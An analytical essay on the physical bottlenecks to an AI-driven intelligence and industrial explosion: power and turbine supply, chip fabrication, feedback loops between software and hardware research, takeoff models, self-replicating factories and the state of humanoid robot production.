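AI labour wouldn't remove the risk of another glut, but customers can take on some of that risk by paying early. SoftBank has already paid GE Vernova more than half the price of nearly 8 GW of equipment for one site in Ohio, though most of the equipment won't ship until 2028 and 2029.

Castings are a physical obstacle to building more turbines. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine must survive gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. A few specialised foundries grow many of these blades as single crystals of nickel alloy in vacuum furnaces, and they also supply jet engine makers. AI could help the foundries reject fewer blades, but a large increase in output would require more furnaces. At GE Vernova, newly installed machines take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output.

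Transformers need a special steel whose crystals line up in one direction, and few mills make it. Workers wind the copper coils of large transformers partly by hand, and take years to learn the job. Of these obstacles, AI would most directly remove the shortage of winders, once robots have enough dexterity. More steel would still require new or converted mills.

AI could help sooner by organising factories better. Mitsubishi reviewed more than 1,000 procedures at its Takasago plant, gave different turbine models their own assembly lines, and reduced how often workers have to reset machines. It expects 30% more output with little new investment. If AI could do similar work at every foundry and transformer plant, output across the supply chain might rise by a similar amount within a year or two. But this would be mostly a one-time gain, and growing demand could absorb it in less than a year.

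### How fast demand could grow

If AI compute doubles each year and each unit of electricity provides 40% more compute than the year before, power demand grows by about 43% a year (2/1.4 ≈ 1.43). ITHome reports that Goldman Sachs expects demand from all US data centers to grow from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027, or 46% a year.

If total demand grows by 43% a year, the new power needed each year grows at the same rate. The table starts from Dylan Patel's estimate that the United States would add about 20 GW of data center capacity in 2026, and assumes all of it is used for AI.

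| Year | New power needed | GE Vernova's planned turbine output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 GW | 20 GW |
| 2028 | 41 GW | 24 GW |
| 2030 | 83 GW | 30 GW |

GE Vernova also sells to utilities around the world, so AI companies can't have all of its turbines. But there are other manufacturers and power sources, and customers worldwide are ordering more than 100 GW of turbines a year. AI companies could outbid other buyers for turbines, but as with wafers, this would give them only a one-time increase in supply. After that, their growth would depend on turbine makers' plans to expand production by 11–14% a year.

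The starting figure of 20 GW may be too high. Gartner (2026) expects data centers worldwide to use 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, 26% more than in 2025, with AI servers using 31% of it. The world's AI servers would therefore use an average of only 20 GW in total. If that grew by 43% a year, AI would need about 9 GW of new power in 2027 and 25 GW in 2030, before allowing for cooling and spare capacity. This estimate is based on average use, while the starting figure measures capacity, which has to cover peak use and sits partly idle while a site fills up. Actual needs probably fall between the two estimates.

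The 40% efficiency gain is uncertain too. Nvidia claims that, when running a model under conditions Nvidia chose, its Vera Rubin system produces ten times as many tokens (fragments of text) per megawatt as its GB200 system, which is about two years older. If all AI work improved that fast, compute could double every year without raising power demand, but the gain would be smaller for other work. If compute tripled each year instead of doubling, power demand would more than double each year even with the 40% gain.

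OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he wants a factory that can produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, a goal discussed in Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. That is 52 GW a year, more than two and a half times GE Vernova's current turbine output.

### Shortage or cost

DIGITIMES argues that power has replaced chips as the binding constraint on AI data centers. More than 2,500 GW of renewable energy, storage and large new loads were waiting for grid connections in mid-2026. Many of these projects will never go ahead, so the queue overstates demand, but developers still have to wait in it. *Quanta warns power shortages may stall next server growth wave* (Lee and Wang, 2026) reports that the president of Quanta, a server maker, also called electricity the most serious constraint, ahead of memory.

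Others expect companies to solve the problem by paying more. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that developers of the largest campuses proposed in 2025 plan to build and run their own power plants off the grid. Ito expects the high cost to push data centers back to utilities.

AI companies can afford expensive power because their hardware costs so much more. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion for 946 MW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $7.6 billion a year. Delta estimates that its fuel cells can produce electricity for about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, including equipment, maintenance and gas. At that price, running a gigawatt of hardware for a year would cost $1.4 billion, including 25% extra power for cooling, compared with about $0.8 billion if grid power cost 7 cents. Fuel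 cells would therefore add around 8% to the yearly cost of hardware and power, which is easily worth paying to start a year earlier.

Data centers might also be able to connect to the grid before utilities finish new plants and lines if they agreed to shut down when demand peaks. Utilities build their grids for a few hours of peak demand each year and have spare capacity for most of the rest. A data center that shut down for 40 hours a year would lose less than 0.5% of its computing time, and it could lose even less by running on batteries during those hours.

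Cost is the main constraint on power for a single company, unless permits or local opposition stop the project. Supply also limits the industry as a whole, at least until the late 2020s, because off-grid plants mostly use the same scarce turbines as utilities and fuel cell factories are still small. Solar panels with batteries have the most room to grow, but few large AI sites depend on them yet.

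Chips are also scarce. In 2028, ASML's machines could support about 38 GW of new AI hardware if they spent a quarter of their time on AI chips, which is close to the 41 GW of new power in the table. Power shortages will probably delay many individual sites, but power is unlikely to be the only limit on AI compute before 2030.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies propose to avoid the grid by putting data centers in orbit, where solar panels can be in sunlight almost all the time. Each square metre of panel receives about 1,360 watts of sunlight. If panels turned a quarter of that into electricity, a gigawatt of hardware would need about 3 square kilometres of them.

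Cooling is harder in orbit than on the ground because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it into space. A flat radiator at 60°C gives off about 1,250 watts per square metre, counting both sides. Radiating a gigawatt would take at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators, and more to offset the heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth.

If the whole system weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, it would weigh 20,000 tonnes and take 200 launches of a rocket that can carry 100 tonnes. The per-kilowatt figure is a guess, since nobody has built a system like this.

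The engineering evidence so far comes from much smaller tests. The start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 processor in November 2025, and Google has exposed its AI chips to a proton beam to see how well they withstand radiation. Neither test involved assembling structures kilometres across, replacing failed chips, or linking thousands of processors closely enough for a large training run. Orbital data centers would also need just as many chips, so they would not ease the shortages at ASML and TSMC.

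## What hardware adds once software gains slow

New fabs, lithography machines and power plants take years to build, while an AI company can start using better software as soon as it works. An intelligence explosion would therefore probably begin in software. The software gains may run out, though, and hardware could then determine how long the explosion lasts.

Software gains would slow if each improvement were much harder to find than the last, or if some part of the software reached a ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of what a chip can do, AI can at most double their efficiency. And if AI improved only some parts of the software, the other parts would come to account for nearly all of the remaining cost. The result would be a temporary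 "growth spurt".

The fastest feedback loops may stop producing gains first. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But Ord expects the gains from this to end soon unless the model inside the scaffold also improves.

### Two weak loops can accelerate together

Suppose that AI researchers work on both software and chips, and that doubling effective compute doubles the number of AI researchers. Suppose also, for now, that better chips replace old ones immediately.

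Suppose r is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Doubling cumulative research in both then gives 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by hardware, so it doubles 1.2 times. The AI workforce is then 2.3 times as large (2^1.2), while cumulative research has only doubled, so the next doubling of research takes less time.

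The same argument works for any two values of r. If research effort grows at a rate g, software efficiency settles at a growth rate of r(software) × g and chip performance at r(chips) × g. AI labour grows at the sum of these rates. It outpaces the research effort that produced it, and growth speeds up, if

r(software) + r(chips) > 1

How AI divides its time between software and chips doesn't affect this condition as long as each keeps a fixed share, because a smaller share lowers the amount of chip research but not its growth rate. The value of r for chips has to be the one for thinking alone, since AI labour doesn't supply the test wafers.

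The table shows how much difference the combination makes if λ is 1 and AI labour takes 12 months to double the first time.

| | r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.7 | 16 months | 14 years | 53 years |
| Chips alone | 0.5 | 24 months | 512 years | 1,023 years |
| Both together | 1.2 | 11 months | 4 months | 6 years |

Hardware also helps if it improves for reasons unrelated to AI. Twice as much hardware runs twice as many AI researchers, who produce 0.7 doublings of software efficiency. That adds 0.7 doublings of AI labour, which produces another 0.49 doublings of software efficiency, and so on. The series 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + … adds up to 3.3 doublings, so doubling the hardware eventually makes AI labour ten times as large as it would have been. If r were 0.5 instead of 0.7, AI labour would be four times as large.

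### Why the acceleration can start slowly

New chips don't replace old ones immediately. Suppose that improvements designed during one three-year cycle reach data centers in the next, and that software has time to respond fully within each cycle. If AI labour doubles during the first cycle, chips improve by half a doubling in the second. Each doubling of hardware leads to 3.3 doublings of AI labour, so labour grows by about 1.7 doublings in the second cycle. Every later cycle also brings 1.7 times as many doublings as the one before.

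| Years | Doublings in the latest cycle | AI labour compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 times |
| 6 | 1.7 | 6 times |
| 9 | 2.8 | 44 times |
| 12 | 4.6 | 1,100 times |

This loop accelerates throughout, but AI labour grows by only about 36% a year over the first six years. By comparison, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the stock of AI chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. A loop can therefore meet the condition for acceleration and still, for years, add little to the growth from ordinary investment.

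The delay affects how fast AI labour grows but doesn't change the condition. If each cycle took 18 months, AI labour would grow 1,100-fold in six years instead of 12. AI could shorten the cycle by designing chips faster, but the cycle can't be shorter than the time needed to make them.

Once a feedback loop's cycles can't get any shorter, it grows at a fast but steady rate, and Ord expects this growth to level off eventually at some limit. If software and hardware each followed this pattern, software could level off while hardware was still speeding up. AI progress might then come in two bursts with a slower period between them.

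### Forethought's odds

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought estimated the chance that progress would accelerate once AI had automated each kind of work. They set aside human obstacles, such as regulation or a decision to stop.

| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software alone | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
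| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| All three | about 90% |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts r above 1. On that basis, it concludes that AI able to do all AI research might produce far better systems within months, without more chips. The main reasons for doubt are that experiments need computing power and new models take time to train.

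Chip technology has a better record, with an r of about 4 after most of Forethought's adjustments. The odds are still only 65%, presumably because today's chips may be close to the limits of their technology.

Chip production has the best odds because it can grow without new ideas. If robots can build both fabs and more robots, output grows at least exponentially until materials or energy run short. Any improvement in the machines then makes growth accelerate. Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion for the whole economy in a review of economic models. Across those models, fully automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, but automating research may not be.

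Forethought's combined estimate of 75% is lower than it would be if the loops were independent. If software and chip technology had independent 50% and 65% chances of accelerating, the chance of at least one accelerating would be 82.5%, even before counting cases where they accelerate only in combination. The 75% makes sense if the same problem could hold back both loops. For example, AI might be worse at finding new ideas than the models assume.

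All five figures are judgements. Davidson and colleagues describe their explanations as qualitative and based on mathematical work that was then unpublished. The odds cover acceleration at any speed, so the 12-year example above would count.

### How far each loop could go

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that, before reaching physical limits, the software loop could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude (13 in the paper's summary), the chip technology loop by 6, and the chip production loop by 5 on Earth. Together, the two hardware loops could add 11 orders of magnitude, almost as much as software. If a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 keeps taking three orders of magnitude, software could provide four such jumps and hardware between three and four more.

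The software figure is the least certain, because no known physical law sets it. People learn from far less data than current models do, which suggests that software could improve a lot, but nobody knows how much better than a brain it could get.

For chips, physics gives a clearer guide. Landauer's limit is the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit, and ordinary chips erase bits constantly as they overwrite old results. The limit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

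Nvidia's Rubin chip performs about 5 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. If it draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, each operation uses 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. At Landauer's limit, that energy would be enough to erase about 140 million bits. A 16-bit multiplication in ordinary circuits might need to erase only 100 to 1,000 bits, so chips could become 140,000 to 1.4 million times as efficient. That range of five to six orders of magnitude fits Forethought's estimate.

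Real chips may never get that close, because transistors running near the limit make too many errors. But reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond that limit. At the recent pace of 1.4-fold a year, chips would take about 40 years to improve by six orders of magnitude.

Gaining five orders of magnitude from chip production would mean 100,000 times as many chips. If the world's AI servers now use an average of 20 GW, and power use per chip stayed the same, the larger stock would need 2,000 TW. That is about 100 times humanity's present energy use and about 1% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

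Forethought describes three scenarios, depending on which loops the explosion needs:

- In a software intelligence explosion, better software is enough. Progress could speed up within months on existing chips, inside a single company.
- In an AI-technology intelligence explosion, software fades without better chips, but existing fabs can make them. The explosion then has to wait for new designs and manufacturing processes, and it involves firms such as TSMC and ASML.
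- In a full-stack intelligence explosion, AI also has to expand chip production. Growth depends on robots, construction and energy, so it would probably take years to become very fast.

The scenarios could also follow one another. If software improved a thousandfold and then stalled, the resulting AI would be much better at designing chips and robots. The hardware loops would then start with a far more capable workforce than if they had come first.

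### What the formal models assume

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presents an early formal model that includes both hardware and software. In the model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. AI then helps with hardware research, software research and the rest of the economy, while companies spend more on chips. Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.

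That result depends heavily on how much more compute the last tasks need than the first. Davidson's central assumption was that they need 10,000 times as much. Growing investment supplies part of this increase, so progress in the model can be fast even if software returns are modest.

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investors decide how much to spend on chips by weighing future profits from automation against what they could consume now. Expanding too quickly costs extra. Research spending improves both hardware and software. In typical runs, economic growth rises far above its historical rate before AI can do every task. The extra cost partly represents delays in building fabs, but a company in the model can always expand faster by paying more, which a real company can't do when its supplier has no machines to sell.

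The 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which produced infinite growth within six years, treats hardware research as one of several linked fields. Halperin and Houlden, who did the unpublished mathematics behind Forethought's odds, co-wrote it. A matrix shows how strongly each field's progress speeds up every other field, and growth accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of its overall strength, is above 1. For two fields that share one AI workforce, this means their values of r must add up to more than 1.

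Davidson and colleagues find that growth can be explosive even while AI can't do some tasks, if automation spreads to those tasks quickly enough. The six-year figure is less convincing for hardware, because making chips will always take some time and Ord's proof rules out infinite growth in any loop with a minimum delay.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* holds computing power fixed in its main calculation, partly because its authors expect wider economic loops to be slower. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many AI tests. Raising the score by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. Software efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort, so each point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more chips. Engineers' reports suggest the actual gain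 has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

The software loop is therefore at about 60% of the strength it needs (9/15). In the paper's extended model, better AI also earns money that pays for more chips, and the loops' strengths add together. To supply the missing 40%, each ECI point would have to raise spending on computing power by about 6%.

Recent growth suggests that this is possible. If software efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, or grown by 6–7% per point. But this calculation attributes all of the new revenue to better models, when some of it came from customers who were slow to adopt AI. It also ignores the delay between earning money and having working chips. The loop through revenue is probably weaker than it looks, though it could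 still matter a great deal as the software loop gets stronger.

### Experiments may need more chips from the start

Chan and colleagues focus on software because AI is improving rapidly at the work that produces software advances, and because the software loop takes far less time to complete than the hardware loops. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months.

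The opposing view is that software research already depends on hardware, because researchers have to test their ideas on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments and other runs that didn't lead directly to a product. If experiments are the bottleneck, a million AI researchers at a company with no spare chips would have to wait to test their ideas.

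Suppose thinking and experiments each make up a fixed share of research effort, and better software increases only the thinking. As with chip research, progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by thinking's share is above 1. Thinking must therefore make up at least 53% of research effort if r is 1.9, and at least 83% if r is 1.2. One estimate the paper cites puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing models. If that were thinking's share, r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate, so the software loop would fade with r at 1.2 or 1.9.

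More hardware avoids this problem because it runs both more AI researchers and more experiments. Doubling the chips doubles research effort, whatever the relative shares of thinking and experiments. If thinking's share is a third, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only 26%. On this view, hardware is decisive from the start, well before software approaches any limit.

The main question is whether better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new training method halves the computation needed for a useful test, the same chips can run twice as many tests, and the shares no longer matter. But if researchers can trust a result only when the test is nearly as large as a full training run, better software won't let them run many more tests. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion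 if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Whether they have to is unknown. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small models, and AI might improve these predictions or waste fewer tests on bad ideas.

Past progress can't settle how much software gains depend on hardware, because AI companies' staff, their computing power for experiments and the efficiency of their software have all roughly tripled each year. But one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that hardware matters. It puts efficiency gains in the main training run at 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If so, some of what looks like software progress happened because companies kept buying more chips.

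Better evidence would have to come from inside AI companies. The paper suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The balance between labour and computing power may also be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

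Whether experiments are the bottleneck in software progress will matter more when the supply of chips grows more slowly. Computing power for experiments has been growing about threefold a year. By the late 2020s, however, the supply of lithography machines may limit growth in the computing power added each year to about 1.8-fold, unless AI chips take a larger share of the machines. If experiments are the bottleneck, software progress would then slow even if AI did all the research.

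## Robots that build robots

More fabs, lithography machines and power plants would need more skilled workers than these industries can quickly train. Robots could do the work, but someone would have to build millions of them first. That gets easier if robots can build robots, because each batch can then help build the next.

In a network of factories that copies itself, one factory might cast metal while others cut gears, wind motors, make chips and assemble the robots that work in all of them. The network has copied itself once it has built a second set of factories, including their machine tools. Forethought expects many of the early robots to be humanoid because today's equipment is designed for human workers.

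### From von Neumann to a lunar factory

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. His answer appeared after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed. Von Neumann's design has a constructor that builds whatever its instructions describe, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller that runs both. The machine carries instructions for building these three parts.

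The constructor follows the instructions to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The copier then duplicates the instructions without interpreting them, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine. Without this copying step, the instructions would have to contain a description of themselves, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. Living cells also use DNA as instructions for building proteins and copy it when they divide.

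Von Neumann solved the logical problem of self-replication but left out manufacturing. In one version, the machine floats among ready-made parts and only has to find and join them. In another, it is a pattern on a grid of cells and has no physical parts.

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, proposed landing a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots would dig up lunar soil, chemical plants would extract useful materials, and other machines would turn these into parts. The factory would take about a year to copy itself. If every copy did the same, one seed factory would become about 1,000 in ten years. NASA never built the factory, so its mass and copying time are design estimates.

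The group thought a factory might make 90–96% of its own mass and import the rest from Earth. The imports, often called vitamins, would be light parts that are hard to make, such as computer chips and precision bearings.

### Why closure matters

Closure is the share of its own parts that a self-copying production system can make for itself. A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure by mass needs 4 tonnes of imports for each copy. If outsiders can supply 40 tonnes a year, the system can make at most ten copies a year, however many factories it already has:

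most copies per year = yearly imports ÷ (mass of one factory × (1 − closure))

The table starts with one factory. Each factory makes one copy a year until the 40 tonnes of imports run short.

| Closure | Imports per copy | Most copies per year | Factories after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 | 36 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 | 76 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 | 224 |
| 100% | None | No limit | 1,024 |

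At 96% closure, growth stops being exponential in the fifth year. Even if suppliers expanded by 5% a year, the number of factories would eventually grow only at that rate.

The share of mass made locally is a reasonable measure of a lunar factory's self-sufficiency, because rockets have to carry the imports. It can be misleading on Earth, because a robot's chips weigh very little but making them takes fabs, EUV machines and ASML's thousands of suppliers. A robot industry could make 99.9% of its own mass and still have to wait for chips.

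On the other hand, the world economy already makes all its own machines and parts, though it relies on people for labour. A robot industry on Earth could therefore start by buying nearly everything from existing suppliers, then build its own factories for whatever ran short.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In a May 2025 Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to raise physical output before robots can replace manual workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch what they do and advise them. AI could also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise output about tenfold by making workers twice as productive, running firms three times as well and doubling the number of manual workers. These factors multiply to 12, which they round down.

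The evidence for each factor is weak. For individual workers, Forethought notes that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, but pay also depends on things like location and industry. It also cites studies suggesting that workers three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the top 1 in 700, produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. AI advice would have to bring an average worker up to that level, although some of the difference probably comes from strength and years of practice.

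The threefold gain for firms comes from comparing top firms with average ones. Top firms often have better machines and hire better workers, so the comparison partly counts the same gain twice. AI couldn't improve the machines quickly without robots, as Forethought acknowledges. When Mitsubishi reorganised its turbine plant at Takasago, it expected 30% more output, far less than a threefold gain.

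Forethought gives no source for its claim that office workers displaced by AI would double the number of manual workers. Even if that many people switched, they would need tools and machines. If 1% more labour adds 0.6% to output when equipment stays the same, twice as many workers would produce only about 1.5 times as much.

Multipliers of 1.5 for workers, 1.7 for firms (the low end of the studies behind Forethought's figure) and 1.5 for the extra labour would together raise output about fourfold. That seems more realistic than tenfold, though it also assumes enough materials and energy. The gain would be smaller where machine capacity limits output, as in a fab that already runs day and night.

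AI-directed labour gives a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently. Fully autonomous robot factories would remove that limit. Forethought expects the change to be gradual, with people keeping the jobs where they have the greatest advantage until robots are better at everything. The number of robots could then double, at first perhaps once a year.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see would build things from tiny pieces. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later podcast, calls this atomically precise manufacturing. Smaller machines could copy themselves faster, partly because they have more surface area for their mass and can take in materials more quickly. Bacteria already copy themselves, but nobody has made a microscopic machine that can build arbitrary products, though an industrial explosion could progress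 far without one.

### Robots in use

Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). China installed 59% of them. The number of robots in use reached 5 million, more than twice the number seven years earlier. The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which implies growth of about 7% a year from 2026.

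Factories worldwide now have 152 robots for every 10,000 employees, and South Korea has the highest ratio, at 1,066, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). If every country matched South Korea's ratio, the world would have about 35 million industrial robots. Even South Korean factories employ more than nine people for each robot, and most industrial robots only repeat movements that engineers have programmed.

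Some of these machines already help to make robots. A photograph in the federation's press collection shows robots from the Japanese company Yaskawa assembling other robots, and another shows a robot smoothing the edges of gear parts. These examples are single steps and don't establish how much of a robot's production people could leave to machines.

Humanoids are much rarer. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, the federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, excluding consumer and military models. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, that companies produced about 16,000. Marco Wang of the research firm Interact Analysis puts production above 20,000.

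Few of these humanoids did useful work. Wang estimates that about 10% went into real-world applications, mostly small trials, while the rest went largely to research, data collection and entertainment. Carmakers, among the main early users, had at most a few dozen in a plant. Humanoid production had been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière doubt the trend is reliable, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers didn't need the robots to be productive.

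Manufacturers have also missed their targets. Tesla planned to make 5,000 of its Optimus humanoids in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. By Tesla's results call in July 2026, the company had not publicly confirmed that its new production line had made any robots, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

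Prices for humanoid robots vary widely, though a low price matters little until the robot can do a job. The Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, 1X charges $20,000 for its household robot Neo, and Figure's humanoid costs about $130,000.

### What robots can do reliably

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assesses robots that act without human control. The table gives some of its results from February 2026, several of which come from the robots' makers.

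| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving varied warehouse items | Over 99% | Similar |
| Folding napkins (Dyna) | 99.4% | 60% |
| Sorting packages (Figure) | About 95% | 25% |
| Folding jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | 10% or less |
| Difficult household tasks, such as using a key (Physical Intelligence) | 52% on average | 20% for the key |

Robots do best at simple tasks in surroundings that engineers can adapt for them. Assembly is harder. In the closest thing to a furniture-assembly demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, the robot positioned planks while a person drove all the screws. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. That is closer to the work of building a robot, but the claim covers only one task in one factory.

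Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places. Most demonstrations use a robot trained for that particular task and setting. A robot industry would need machines that can switch jobs without months of preparation.

Small error rates also add up over a long job. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step assembly only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will finish 90% of the time.

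Industrial trials of humanoids are not at that level yet. Humanoid.guide's *Field notes · Day one* (2026), from a September conference in Stuttgart, describes a trial in which a humanoid picked up and placed rubber parts with 85% success, at 12 seconds per attempt. At that rate, it would fail about 360 times in an eight-hour shift. Renault and another team reported that motors overheated after two or three hours. A Siemens speaker said prototypes ran for two to four hours, while factories need them to work shifts of 8 to 12 hours.

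### Parts for millions of humanoids

Denain and Rivière examined how quickly manufacturers could produce robots if the machines suddenly became good enough to do most manual work. They assumed that human managers and workers would run the expansion, and compared the parts in a fairly simple humanoid with the world's current production of each part.

The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are plentiful. The table shows how many humanoids the world could make each year if it used its whole supply of each part for them.

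| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times production in 2025. The limit would be lower in practice because other industries need reducers too. More dexterous hands would also lower it. Tesla's current design has about 50 motorised joints per hand, and if enough manufacturers copied it, each robot might need three times as many reducers.

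Reducers, motors and related parts are also the most expensive components of the robot. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts actuators, the units that move the joints, at 40–60% of the cost of parts. Musk told analysts that Optimus had "no existing supply chain".

Reducers should still be much easier to scale than chips, because reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 under existing plans, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

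Robot factories also take time to build. A plant in China might take 6 to 9 months with unlimited funding, while one in the West usually takes two years or more. Converting an old car plant can take 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, close to what Musk plans for Terafab. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build these plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 could run them.

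If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million is plausible, but more than 15 million would require unusual luck. Even at 10 million a year, making a billion humanoids would take a century.

These estimates leave out robots that help to build robots. Capable robots could construct factories and make reducers, and 10 million of them would far outnumber the 80,000 to 160,000 workers in the example. Labour would therefore stop being scarce soon after the first large batches of robots. The robots would still need machine tools to cut and finish the gears, so the expansion would depend on how quickly they could make those tools too.

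### Would general AI bring capable robots?

All of this assumes that robots become much more capable. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder argues that they will once AI can do any job a person can do remotely. Mechanical engineering and animation, for example, require spatial reasoning and predicting how objects move, and some remote work requires real-time control. An AI with all these skills could also operate machinery.

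People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also used remotely controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Binder concludes that robot hardware is already good enough and mainly lacks a competent operator. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple split hook, which is cruder than today's robot hands. Factories could also attach tools directly to robot arms, so the robots wouldn't need hands.

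Recent progress in robotics gives this argument some support. Rivière and Denain report that the leading companies working on the hardest tasks all start with a general model trained on broad data. The Toyota Research Institute tested one such model in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all tasks. The robotics company Figure uses OpenAI's models to help its robots track their progress through a job.

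But Binder's argument depends heavily on its definition. Operating a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job must be able to operate robots. AI might automate software, chip design and most office work well before it meets that definition. There are far more recordings of office work than of physical work, as Forethought notes, and physical data is expensive to collect.

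The shortage of data may matter less for a more capable AI. The Chinese company AgiBot holds 2 million hours of robot data, according to Humanoid.guide. People learn physical skills from much less, since a 20-year-old has been awake for only about 120,000 hours. An AI that learned as efficiently could learn these skills from existing data. Today's robots don't learn that efficiently. Renault and its partner Wandercraft, for example, need about six months to teach a humanoid one industrial skill.

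Touch is a harder problem for some tasks. The person who set the household challenge called turning the key "a crazy hard precision skill", especially without force sensing. Even the amputee's hook lets its wearer feel some force through the cable. But surgeons have done delicate work through robots with little sense of touch, so good vision and careful control can partly replace touch.

Better AI would also make robots more reliable by letting them detect mistakes and try again. If a robot fails 5% of the time and a second attempt is just as likely to succeed as the first, 0.25% of tasks fail twice. Retrying doesn't help when the failure breaks the part, or when the same problem would make both attempts fail.

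Intelligence can do less about worn gears, short battery life and overheating. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked 12 hours a day at a quarter of human speed, it would take 11 months, not counting repairs. The International Federation of Robotics' *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) points out that humanoids also have to compete with ordinary automation on maintenance costs, energy use and the time each task takes. Fixed arms avoid some of these problems because they draw power from the building instead of a battery.

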